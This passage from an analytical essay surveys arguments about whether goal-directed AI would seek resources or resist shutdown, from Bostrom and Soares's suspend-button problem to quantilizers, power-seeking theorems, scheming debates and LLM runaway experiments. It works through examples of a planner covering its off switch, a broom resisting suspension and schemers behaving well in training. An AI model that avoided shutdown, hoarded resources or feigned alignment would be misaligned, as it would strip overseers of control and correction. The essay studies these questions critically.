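Bostrom makes a similar argument about goals limited to one place. An agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet could still use resources from the rest of the universe to work out better ways of running the planet or to build stronger defenses around it. He expects acquiring more resources to take less and less effort once self-replicating space probes exist, so even a marginal benefit could justify continuing. He also lists cases where expansion might not be worthwhile, such as when the agent lacks the technology to expand easily or when rivals have already taken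 what is available.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a machine whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. An extra paperclip would spoil the result, so the machine has no reason to make as many as it can. But it can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it could keep inspecting and recounting the paperclips, and building computers to help it think about how it might have failed. This is the 32-paperclip argument with a larger number. The next section covers whether limits on cost or on the required certainty would stop such a machine.

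### Coffee, scores and steering

Russell argues that an even more ordinary achievement goal, fetching coffee, can lead a robot to preserve itself. The robot in his example has no separate goal of surviving, but "it is hard to fetch the coffee if you are dead". In planning terms, a precondition of fetching coffee is that the robot still works, so staying in working order can become a subgoal, even if the robot only has to fetch one cup.

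Russell describes AI researchers as having pursued several ideas of intelligence in the early years, including logical reasoning, before a consensus formed around agents that maximally achieve their objectives. His theory assigns a number, called a utility, to each state of the world and another, called a reward, to each step from one state to the next. Under a common assumption about preferences, the value of a sequence of states is the sum of its rewards, possibly with later ones counting for less.

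The coffee goal fits this scheme whether the robot gets a single reward for one cup or a reward for every cup. The term "coffee-fetching" doesn't specify which, although the difference greatly affects what the robot would do after delivering the first cup.

Another of Russell's examples shows that a numerical objective can also end. In backgammon, the reward is zero until the game is over and then lies between −192 and +192. A program playing one game maximizes a quantity, but that quantity has a finite range and the program can add to it only once. A person in a garden may enjoy smelling a rose, but not 100 times in a row. For Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, more games can always add more value.

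Russell's remedy is to keep the machine uncertain about what people value, so that it has to learn this from them and has reason to let them switch it off. Its goal is still to maximize a quantity, the realization of human values.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a widely used definition of an optimizer in their 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. An optimizer, in their sense, searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside the system. This wording is that of a quantity. STRIPS searches through possible plans and has an explicit goal formula, but it looks for a plan that passes a test, so it fits the definition only if we count passing as a score of 1 and failing as 0. (Whether trained neural networks contain anything like a separate objective is a question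 for a later section.)

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* defines *agentic planning* in a way that is much closer to STRIPS. A system engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. STRIPS had a goal formula and a world model, and Shakey's action routines carried out its plans. The definition doesn't specify whether an objective is a condition or a quantity. Carlsmith argues that systems with this ability and a good understanding of the world may seek power, because power helps with many objectives. This means-ends argument can start from either kind of goal.

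Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also use broad terms in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describing intelligence as a combination of predicting the world and steering it toward chosen outcomes. Steering could mean aiming for a single outcome, like the thermostat of 2001, or for ever more of something, and the word alone does not show which they mean.

Taken in order, the texts divide as follows:

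| Text | The machine's goal | Kind | What it is said to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | A purpose chosen by people, such as maximum output of bottles | Either; the bottle example is a quantity | Carries out the wrong purpose before people can step in |
| Minsky's example | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Condition | Takes over resources to build computers |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Desired states with numerical desirabilities | Both, with the difference stated | Forms convergent subgoals, depending on the supergoal |
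| Omohundro, 2008 | Playing and winning chess | Quantity | Protects itself and acquires resources |
| Bostrom, 2012 | Counting sand, calculating pi, making paperclips | Both | Acquires resources and removes threats |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Exactly one million paperclips | Condition, pursued by a maximizer | Keeps counting and checking |
| Russell | Fetching coffee | Condition in the example, quantity in the theory | Avoids being switched off |
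| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | An objective function inside the system | Quantity | Searches for options with high scores |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Objectives | Not specified | Plans, and may seek power |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Chosen outcomes | Not specified | Steers the world toward them |

Goals of maximizing a quantity are most common in formal theories, and goals of meeting a condition are most common where an author wants a harmless-sounding task. Danger is more surprising when it comes from a request for a single proof or cup of coffee than from an order for as many paperclips as possible. But the reader may then apply conclusions about a machine that always has more to gain to one whose task has an end. Among these arguments, Yudkowsky's discussion of once-off goals and Bostrom's example of 32 paperclips address this difference most directly. Yudkowsky emphasizes that a once-off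 goal leaves the machine with nothing to do, while Bostrom emphasizes that the paperclip maker can still reduce its uncertainty about whether it has reached its goal. Both can be right, since a machine may be unsure whether it has reached a goal even if nothing can undo that goal once it is reached.

### Whom do these authors cite?

Bostrom's phrase "means-ends reasoning" closely resembles "means-ends analysis", but his 2012 paper does not cite Newell, Simon, Fikes or Nilsson. Bostrom calls Omohundro's two 2008 papers "pioneering" and says that the same idea underlies his own discussion of convergence. He also cites Yudkowsky's later work and compares the orthogonality thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action.

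Bostrom's reference list includes *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig that teaches planning in the STRIPS tradition, so an indirect influence is possible. But he cites the book on a different topic, the value of information in decision theory. Philosophers also discussed means and ends long before computers, as Aristotle's doctor shows, so a philosopher could arrive at the phrase without GPS. On this evidence, the paper resembles the early planning programs but does not clearly derive from them.

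Russell's essay also cites none of the four. Russell credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with the utility function, Wiener with the warning about purposes, and Omohundro with the argument that machines will act to preserve their own existence. He knew the planning literature, having co-written a textbook that covers it, but he takes the essay's formal account of goals from decision theory and economics. He also cites Minsky's unpublished 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* to show that a respected AI researcher had shared the concern.

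Yudkowsky comes closest to acknowledging the older programs. Beside a diagram of goals and choices, he tells readers not to worry about its "classical-AI look", because the boxes stand for complex memories and experiences and need not be separate data structures. He evidently saw that the diagram resembled earlier work in AI, though he does not name a particular program there. Carlsmith's world models, plans and objectives match parts of STRIPS even more closely, but these ideas had been common in AI for decades by 2021, so the match does not show that he took them from Fikes and Nilsson.

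## Would an agent with a reachable goal still seek resources or resist shutdown?

Omohundro's chess robot always has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could play another game. A robot that has to deliver one box has no such reason once the box has arrived. It may have one before then, though, and it may never be completely sure the box has arrived.

### A planner and an off switch

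Fikes and Nilsson did not discuss whether STRIPS would protect itself, so the answer below is derived from the program's rules. The example is the robot that has to open a door, go through it and push a box into room 2.

If the world model contains nothing about whether the robot is running, STRIPS cannot plan to keep it running. Subgoals come from the preconditions of operators, and no precondition includes the robot's being on. The program would therefore make the same plan even if someone were about to switch the robot off.

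Making "the robot is running" a precondition of every operator would not by itself lead STRIPS to plan against shutdown. The statement is true at the start, so there is no difference for STRIPS to remove. In the STRIPS model, only the robot's own actions change the world, and none of its operators deletes the statement, so it stays true throughout the plan.

A planner that can represent outside events, however, could plan to prevent its own shutdown. Suppose its model predicts that the owner will press the off switch after the robot's second action. The three-step plan fails because the robot will be off when it should push the box. If the model also includes a cover that makes the switch impossible to press, the planner can find a four-step plan that begins with covering the switch, a step it finds in the same way as "open the door".

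Whether the robot covers the switch depends on the details of the problem. If the owner will press the switch after the third action, the original plan works without the cover. If the planner has no operator for covering the switch, it finds no plan. Adding "the switch is uncovered" to the goal doesn't help much, since the robot can cover the switch, deliver the box and then uncover it. The owner would have to require the switch to stay uncovered throughout, which is a maintenance goal. The planner would then find no plan, and the owner could switch the robot off.

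Usually a robot would not know whether anyone was going to press the switch. Let the chance be 0.02 that the owner presses it before the robot finishes, and suppose that covering it first removes this risk and that nothing else can go wrong. What the robot does then depends on the rule for choosing a plan:

| Rule | Three steps, switch uncovered | Four steps, switch covered | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
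| Accept the first plan with a probability of at least 0.95 | 0.98, passes | 1, passes | Whichever the planner finds first |
| Accept the first plan with a probability of at least 0.99 | 0.98, fails | 1, passes | Cover the switch |
| Maximize the probability of success | 0.98 | 1 | Cover the switch |
| 10 points for success, minus 1 per planned action | 9.8 − 3 = 6.8 | 10 − 4 = 6 | Leave the switch alone |

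Under the last rule, the robot covers the switch only if delivery is worth more than 50 points, because covering it deducts one point and raises the probability of success by 0.02.

All four robots have the same reachable goal. In this example, none of them has any use for the cover once the box is in room 2, assuming each robot can tell when it has finished.

### Filling a cauldron

Nate Soares questioned that assumption in a 2017 talk, published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He then headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the talk and studies how to direct advanced AI toward useful ends. In his example, from Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom won't stop.

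Soares imagines that Mickey has written the broom's program. The utility function gives 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program looks through the available actions, predicts how each would turn out, and chooses the one with the highest expected score it can find in the time it has.

One fault in this program is that its utility function omits almost everything else Mickey cares about. Soares sketches a fuller version that subtracts 10 if the workshop floods and a million if someone dies, and adds 0.2 if the result is funny. The other fault is that the program maximizes its expected score, which for a 0-1 function is the probability of success. This would be a problem even if nobody could damage the workshop. If the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to raise that probability slightly. It fetches more water in case the cauldron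 has a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim.

Soares points out that the function is bounded and looks like a limited task. It does not award a point for every bucket, which would give the program an obvious reason to overfill the cauldron. The effort becomes open-ended only because the program maximizes the function's expected value. Yudkowsky made the same argument in an earlier talk, published as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Alignment*. He adds that the broom makes more brooms in case something happens to the first. It has no drive to survive or reproduce, but extra brooms make a full cauldron slightly more likely.

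As with Bostrom's 32 paperclips, how far the broom goes depends on what its utility function subtracts for further effort. Suppose there is a 0.01 chance that it has failed, and that each check, including any repair, halves this chance:

| Checks | Probability of success | Gain from the last check | Score if each check costs 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.994 |
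| 2 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.9955 |
| 3 | 0.99875 | 0.00125 | 0.99575 |
| 4 | 0.999375 | 0.000625 | 0.995375 |

A broom that only maximizes its probability of success never stops checking. If each check carries a penalty of 0.001, the broom stops after three, because a fourth would add less than 0.001 to that probability. A broom that needs only a 0.95 probability of success makes no checks.

Even a very small penalty for each check limits the effort in this example. If the penalty were a thousand times smaller, the second broom would make thirteen checks instead of three. But somebody has to include it in the broom's utility function, like the penalty for breaking the vase in the light-switch example. The second fault is therefore easy to fix in theory, but the fix depends on solving at least part of the first.

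Mickey's function also doesn't specify when the cauldron has to be full. If the task were to have it full at noon, nothing the broom did afterward could change whether it had succeeded, so all its actions would then have the same expected utility, much as in Yudkowsky's discussion of once-off goals. Before noon, the deadline would not stop the broom from using every resource within reach.

### A button that the broom leaves alone

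The broom scores 0 if someone switches it off before the cauldron is full, so it has a reason to prevent that. Soares asks whether a different utility function could remove this reason. In his first attempt, the broom scores 1 for a full cauldron if nobody has pressed a suspend button, and 1 for suspending itself if somebody has.

This gives the broom a reason to influence whether anyone presses the button. If it expects to fill the cauldron with probability 0.9 and to suspend itself with probability 0.99, it gains 0.09 by getting someone to press the button. If suspending itself looks harder than filling the cauldron, it gains by keeping people away from the button.

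The next attempt adds a correction, θ, to the score for suspending:

θ = best expected score from filling − best expected score from suspending

Here θ is 0.9 − 0.99 = −0.09, so the broom expects a score of 0.9 whether or not anyone presses the button. It no longer gains by influencing people, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. If the mechanism breaks and suspension works only half the time, θ rises to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the expected score after a press is still 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Soares explains that the broom behaves as if the chance of a press were zero. It won't tamper with the button, but it will accept an update that removes the code connected to the button, or build helpers that ignore the button.

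At the time of the talk, Soares knew of no method that met his three requirements. People had to be able to switch between the two functions, the broom had to have no incentive to control which one applied, and it had to avoid breaking the switch by accident. Both functions in this example are conditions with nothing to accumulate, so replacing a quantity with an achievement goal does not solve the problem.

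### Limits on effort

One way to restrain the broom is to penalize its impact on the world, but Yudkowsky describes how hard impact is to define. If the penalty counts everything an action affects, a broom that knows about gravity will give every action the same penalty, because every action affects everything. Even moving an arm pulls very slightly on the moon. If the penalty instead measures how far the world departs from what would have happened had the machine done nothing, a machine that cures a cancer patient could reduce its impact by making sure the patient still dies. And because weather is chaotic, almost any action changes where each molecule of air ends up, so the penalty wouldn't deter the machine from rearranging the atmosphere to suit its goal.

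Another proposal is to build a satisficer. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) defines one as an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. In the paper's example, utility equals the number of paperclips and the target is 9. The agent is content when it is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips, and it neither makes more nor keeps recounting them.

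Armstrong worries that a satisficer, an agent that settles for a set level of expected utility, may turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer should achieve at least as much expected utility as a satisficer, so becoming one is an acceptable way for the satisficer to reach its target. Building a separate machine that maximizes paperclips would also be acceptable, and that machine might keep working after the satisficer had stopped.

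The argument shows less than the title suggests. Suppose a satisficer requires a 0.95 probability of success. Continuing unchanged gives it 0.99, and becoming a maximizer gives it 0.9999. Both options pass, and the satisficer's rule gives it no reason to prefer the second. Its choice depends on which option it considers first, or on a tie-breaking rule that the definition leaves out. But the rule doesn't exclude the dangerous option either, which is a serious weakness in a safety measure. Armstrong returned to the subject in several posts in 2015, and the LessWrong index *Satisficer* lists one of them under the title "Satisficers' undefined behaviour". STRIPS can't turn itself into a maximizer because it has no operator that changes its own program, but an AI system that writes software might.

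Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the same institute as Soares, proposed the *quantilizer* in 2016 as a compromise. It starts from a base distribution that gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would choose it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If q is 0.01, the quantilizer chooses among the best 1% of what a person might do.

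This guarantees that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Suppose one in a million of the ways a person might fill a cauldron would flood the workshop. If q is 0.01, the chance of a flood is at most one in 10,000, even if the flooding actions have the highest scores.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is, and it weakens with use. A risk of one in 10,000 per choice adds up to almost one in ten over a thousand separate choices. A smaller q improves performance but brings the quantilizer closer to a maximizer. Some tasks may also be so far beyond human ability that nothing in the top 1% of ordinary actions would work. Ordinary actions are good enough for filling a cauldron, though, so the method best suits modest, reachable goals.

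### What happens if the goal is random?

Soares and Armstrong reason from examples. Others have tried to prove what agents would do across a wide range of goals.

In 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares modeled a universe made of separate regions, only some of which an agent cares about. The agent can take resources from one region and use them in another. If it can make a net gain by taking resources from a region it doesn't care about, and more resources would let it do strictly better elsewhere, its best policy won't leave that region alone. The second condition holds for Bostrom's calculator of pi. It also holds for the broom, by a tiny margin that never quite disappears. It doesn't hold for a robot that can already reach its goal with certainty.

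In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published a more general result for Markov decision processes, where the goal is a reward function over states. They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best policies for most reward functions keep more options open. Shutdown usually closes off options, so for most of these functions the agent does at least as well by avoiding it.

Suppose an agent can end up in any of five final states. One is being off, and it can reach the other four only if it stays on. If its goal is to reach one particular state, chosen at random, it has a reason to avoid shutdown in four cases out of five. But a goal such as "the box is in room 2" is a condition that several states may satisfy, so it corresponds to a set of states, and five states form 32 possible sets. For 15 of these goals, the agent can succeed only by staying on, and for one, only by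 switching off. Shutdown makes no difference for the remaining 16. In 15 of those, being off satisfies the goal and so does at least one other state, and in the last, the empty set, no state satisfies it. Avoiding shutdown is still useful much more often than it is harmful, but half of the goals provide no reason for it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses a different model and reaches a more skeptical conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns each possible course of events a random number for how much Sia wants it. The numbers are independent and have the same average. In a one-off choice between any two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one.

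Three biases do appear when Sia has more than two options or has to make a series of choices:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance.
- Sia is more likely to choose actions that allow more choices later.
- In many simple cases, Sia is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them.

Gallow illustrates the second bias with a game in which Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes and the values Sia places on them come from the same distribution, the first prize is Sia's favorite one time in five, and Sia waits the other four times.

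A bias toward having more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow also describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so if its desires are chosen at random, Sia is more likely to play. Gallow found no general bias toward staying alive or acquiring resources.

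Gallow's result is a good reason not to read "keeps options open" as "seeks power". But it depends on assuming that Sia might want or not want any course of events for its own sake, which makes Sia as likely to dislike having resources as to like having them. Resources mainly matter for what they let an agent do later, and a one-off choice has no later actions for them to help with.

The model also leaves out the goals at issue here. The random numbers vary continuously, so the probability that two courses of events get the same number is zero. A 0-1 utility gives the same number to every outcome in which the box is in room 2, so Sia will never have such a utility. Gallow mentions a reachable goal only as a separate example, in which Sia has to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Acquiring extra resources or improving its own thinking would only delay the delivery.

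### A stick of gum

Reachable goals are central to Sharadin's argument in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. If an action promotes a goal by making success more likely, we have to specify what we are comparing the action with. Acquiring extreme resources may be better than acquiring none for almost any goal, but an agent rarely has to choose between these two. The worrying claim is that extreme resources are better than moderate ones, and Sharadin argues that this is false for many goals. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

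Sharadin distinguishes three kinds of goal:

| Kind | Sharadin's example | Do extreme resources help more than moderate ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Buying a stick of gum | No |
| Humble | Belonging to the middle class | No, they prevent success |
| Open-ended | Calculating the digits of pi | Having them may help, but pursuing them may not |

The last answer depends on the difference between having resources and trying to get them. Pursuing a fortune takes longer than pursuing a modest sum and can go wrong in more ways. Gallow similarly points out that becoming a billionaire would help with many aims, but most people sensibly don't try. So even an agent with an open-ended goal needs some reason to think that seeking resources would be worthwhile.

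The cauldron argument is an objection to the first row of the table. The price of gum might have gone up since yesterday, so a second dollar makes success slightly more likely, and a maximizer would count even a one-in-a-million difference. The disagreement is therefore about whether very small differences matter. They matter to an agent that maximizes probability and has unlimited time, but not to one that accepts a high enough probability or gives up something it values to get more money. Sharadin's example is easier than Soares's because the buyer wants the gum right now, so going to find a second dollar could cause the buyer to fail.

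Sharadin also suggests that society could make the dangerous choice rare by guaranteeing every agent, including AI systems, a basic income. That would help with an agent that would otherwise have nothing, but it would not change the behavior of one that could still gain by having more. Sharadin concedes that open-ended goals could be dangerous if extreme resources promote them, but argues that Bostrom has not shown that most superintelligent agents would have such goals. This is a fair criticism of a claim about almost all goals. It is less reassuring about the goals that companies might actually give their systems, such as raising a profit, because companies don't pick goals at random.

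### Would an agent keep its goal?

Bostrom also expects agents to protect their final goals from change, because an agent that stops pursuing a goal is less likely to reach it. This could be another reason to resist shutdown, if people mean to change the goal before switching the agent back on.

Gallow's model supports preserving one's current desires better than it supports any other intermediate goal on Bostrom's list. In one example, Sia can keep its desires and then choose between two outcomes, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first. This gives three possible results, two of which involve keeping its desires. If all three have random values from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times in three.

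*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. A rational agent takes suitable means to the goals it has. A robot that gives up the goal of delivering a box no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. One could still criticize the robot for giving up a worthwhile goal, but that is a judgment about ends, and the convergence thesis relies only on reasoning about means.

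A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied that this is a dispute about the word "goal", and that the agents to fear are those that care about an outcome the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he could predict that taking it would lead to murders. Yudkowsky uses the same example in his talk on the cauldron.

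The paper may be right about rationality, but a planner will still reject any sequence of actions in which the robot drops the goal halfway and leaves the box where it is, because the search accepts only sequences that reach the goal. Once the box has arrived, a robot with an achievement goal can drop the goal without affecting the result.

### Language models that have to hold a level

The arguments so far concern agents that pursue a goal exactly as defined, which large language models may not do. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two such models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep a quantity near a target. Each model played ten rounds of 100 steps in each of four simple simulations and could see the full history of its actions and rewards.

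In the simplest simulation, the model has to hold one level near a target, as a body does with its temperature. At each step the model chooses how many units to add, but it can't remove any. The level also changes at random by between −5 and +3, falling by one unit per step on average, so the model can stay on target by adding about one unit per step. The model loses no points while the level is within ten units of the target. Beyond that, it loses ten points for each unit of distance from the target.

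The model also earns one point for each unit it adds, so the task is not purely to maintain a condition. But the penalties are much larger than this reward. A model that starts on target and adds 15 units earns 15 points and, if the random change is zero, loses 150, then keeps losing points until the level drifts back down. The simulation reports each reward separately and never gives a total.

The second simulation has two such levels, which don't affect each other. In the third, the model divides up to ten units per step between two running totals, with smaller rewards as each total grows and a penalty for imbalance. In the fourth, it harvests a resource that grows back faster when more of it remains.

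Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, report the results for each simulation:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Hold one level | Both models largely succeeded |
| Hold two levels | Both models often drove one level far above its target, and sometimes neglected the other |
| Balance two totals | Both models often increased one total and ignored the other; a hint about balance helped considerably |
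| Harvest a resource | One model took too little and the other too much, but neither used it up |

Models often failed after a period of good performance and usually didn't recover. When one model had to hold two levels, it added more units at each step than at the step before. Some runs succeeded to the end. Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified these patterns by reading the logs themselves, so what counts as a runaway is partly a judgment.

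The results show that a model can start out holding a target and end up increasing a quantity without limit, even when this loses points, but they don't show that the model has acquired the goal of maximizing. A broom that maximizes the probability of a full cauldron overfills it because that raises its expected score, whereas these models lowered their own scores. In a later abstract, *BioBlue* proposes a simpler explanation, that the models increasingly continue the pattern of their recent actions and lose track of the original instructions. Someone who has typed "5, 6, 7" may type "8" next without wanting a larger number. This doesn't explain why the models managed one level but not two. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

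Developers and safety researchers have also reported AI agents that keep working on a task when they should stop, or that interfere with human oversight. An agent might do this because it hasn't yet met a goal condition, because it is trying to increase some quantity, or because it learned the habit in training, and we can't tell which from the behavior alone.

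## Do trained neural networks keep a goal apart from their knowledge, as planners do?

In STRIPS, the goal is a formula separate from the world model and the operators, so nobody has to infer it from what the robot does. Fikes and Nilsson changed only this formula between their three robot tasks.

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network produces the outputs its developers want. The same weights hold both what the network learns about the world and whatever inclines it to act one way rather than another. Nobody writes a goal formula into the network, and it may not contain anything like one.

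### What orthogonality requires

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The thesis concerns which agents are possible, not how they work inside, so it could be true of neural networks that, unlike STRIPS, have no separate goal. Bostrom allows that it could hold even for a system so alien that it contains nothing like a belief or a desire. Engineers might build one such system that counts sand and another that makes paperclips, without either having a separate part for its goal that anyone could replace.

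Bostrom qualifies the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for a very complex goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. An agent may not count as having a goal unless the goal is connected to the way it makes decisions. The thesis also does not imply that giving a machine a particular goal would be easy, although it was easy with STRIPS if someone could express the goal in the program's notation.

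Even the early programs did not fully separate goals from knowledge. For each GPS task, a person supplied a table of connections and a ranking of differences. These are knowledge about how to get things done, but their usefulness depends on the goal. For instance, giving top priority to missing letters worked on one logic problem but made GPS abandon the right first step on another. GPS's level of intelligence therefore depended on its goal.

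STRIPS needed less fitting because its theorem prover found the differences. But somebody still had to choose which facts and actions to describe, presumably with certain tasks in mind. The operators for climbing on and off boxes, for example, are no use for gathering boxes or going to another room.

### An outermost loop

Everything STRIPS does while running serves its goal. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2022) considers a far more capable system of this kind, called a *wrapper-mind*. A fixed goal in its outermost loop directs all its other reasoning. The goal sits in something like a protected region of memory, so the mind can keep learning, but nothing it learns can change the goal.

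People's goals change over time, unlike a wrapper-mind's. In the post's example, a child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the physics of spin glasses at thirty. A wrapper-mind would use the thirty-year-old's abilities, and eventually far greater ones, to pursue the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship.

STRIPS has this structure during a task, since no operator can change its main goal. But a person replaces that goal between tasks, whereas a wrapper-mind would keep the same goal permanently and apply it to everything.

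In an earlier post, the same blogger asked why an advanced AI would have such a loop. People can reason from ends to means in almost any area, but they don't run their whole lives as a search for one outcome. Planning can serve whichever aim is active at the time. A household robot might call a planner when the mail arrives and again when its battery runs low, without any higher-level formula that governs both tasks. Humans also became far more capable than other apes without acquiring an outermost loop.

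People have built wrappers into some AI systems. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, runs its neural networks inside a search procedure that explores possible continuations of the game. But nostalgebraist points out that such programs play very well even without the search, which counts against the idea that strong performance requires a wrapper.

People might be able to talk an AI out of a bad goal, but only if arguments can change its goals. Donald Hobson, commenting on nostalgebraist's post, imagines a machine whose goal can change, but never because of an argument. It maximizes paperclips until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, and from then on it maximizes staples.

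Another commenter, Darcey, describes a machine that has a fixed instruction to maximize paperclips but must learn from people what a paperclip is. If people start clipping thicker stacks of paper, it makes bigger clips. What counts as a paperclip can change under the same instruction, so the line between wrapper-minds and other minds is not sharp.

### Would training produce such a loop?

Even if the first advanced AI systems are not wrapper-minds, they might turn themselves into wrapper-minds or build some. The standard reason, which Vladimir Nesov gives in the same discussion, is that wrapper-minds are the best at achieving goals. Someone replying to the earlier post illustrates this pressure with Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want different things, so each has a reason to restrain the other. They may also agree to merge into a single agent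 with a compromise goal, so that they stop undoing each other's work.

A later defense of the idea is based on how agents are trained. Suppose training rewards an agent according to some rule R, in situations too varied for any fixed set of habits to cover. The agent then needs a way to generate new habits as it goes. If these served anything other than R, the agent would eventually score badly, and training would correct it. Over time, training should remove competing goals and leave the agent generating habits that serve R. For example, an agent trained to find cheese in mazes should end up able to look for cheese in mazes unlike any it has seen.

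Critics found several gaps in this argument. An agent with a different goal could score just as well by pursuing R for as long as training lasts, so its scores would not distinguish it from an agent whose goal is R. The generator might also be a tool that ordinary habits invoke in unfamiliar situations but that does not control those habits. Evolution provides a partial test. It selected for reproduction, but it produced people who can plan in almost any area without planning everything around having descendants. The defender agreed that the process might stop halfway, as it did with humans, but still expected training to push toward a wrapper-mind.

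The defense supports flexible planning better than it supports a fixed goal. Varied training rewards flexible planning directly, but it favors a single goal only if all the tasks share the same aim. If each task comes with its own goal, as the STRIPS tasks did, training would favor an agent that can take up a goal and later drop it.

### The case against goal realism

In 2024 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued for what they called *goal reductionism*, the view that a network learns many habits that different situations set off, and that its "goal" is just a convenient summary of them. They rejected what they called *goal realism*, the view that a network contains a goal as a distinct inner part, which explains its behavior.

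Belrose and Pope were responding to an argument about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The argument is that many goals would lead an AI to scheme and few would make it sincerely well behaved, so training is likely to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would show that networks never learn anything general. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million four-digit addition problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers to other problems, yet such networks do learn to solve new ones.

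Counting goals might still make sense if networks had a slot that training could fill with almost any goal. Belrose and Pope saw little reason to expect one, because engineers usually get better results by training a whole network at once than by joining separately trained parts.

They also argued that an explicit inner objective need not control what a system does. They imagined a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many ways of performing an operation, and a second network picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Adding more proposals would probably turn up plans that fool the second network, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It would not make the system blackmail the management into canceling all surgery.

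The hospital example is persuasive for a system whose objective only chooses among finished proposals. In STRIPS, the unmet part of the goal determines which operators the program considers. An objective that worked like this inside a network would influence how the network made plans.

Belrose and Pope's last example is a frog that snaps at both flies and little black dots. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had objected that natural selection cannot settle which of the two the frog aims at. Belrose and Pope thought there was nothing to settle, because evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to meet.

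One commenter doubted that this was reassuring and pointed out that fertility in South Korea had fallen to 0.78 children per woman. The dispositions that served human reproduction in the distant past serve it much less reliably in modern conditions. Likewise, whether a frog aims at flies or at dots matters only when some of the dots in its pond aren't flies.

Evan Hubinger, whose definition of an optimizer appeared earlier, objected that the addition example counts functions, while he thinks one should count the programs that compute them. A simple function can be written as a huge number of programs, since one can always add code that does nothing. Counting programs therefore favors simple functions, and correctly predicts that networks will generalize. So counting remains a usable method, but this doesn't show that schemers are common, and Hubinger said he had no airtight proof that they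 would be.

The strongest reply is that humans scheme, and many seem to pursue goals, although it is unclear whether the brain has anything like a separate slot for goals. A network without one might be dangerous in the same way. Belrose and Pope could accept much of this, since they did not deny that goals would describe some AI systems well. They called speculation about hidden inner goals unfalsifiable, but that is true only if researchers can never see enough of what happens inside a network to test it.

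### A rhyme chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated parts of the network with *features*, units that often correspond to a recognizable idea such as a word or a sound. They then strengthened or suppressed features in the original model to see what changed.

In one test, the researchers asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", so the model was preparing for the ending as it wrote. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In 25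 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

Replacing the target word is similar to replacing the goal formula in STRIPS, since the model applies the same knowledge of English to a new ending. The paper calls this "goal-maximizing behavior", but ending with "rabbit" is a condition a line either meets or doesn't. The target lasts for only one line and the model derives it from the line before, so it is more like a subgoal than a final goal. The experiment doesn't show whether the model has any lasting goal behind it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a target word in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

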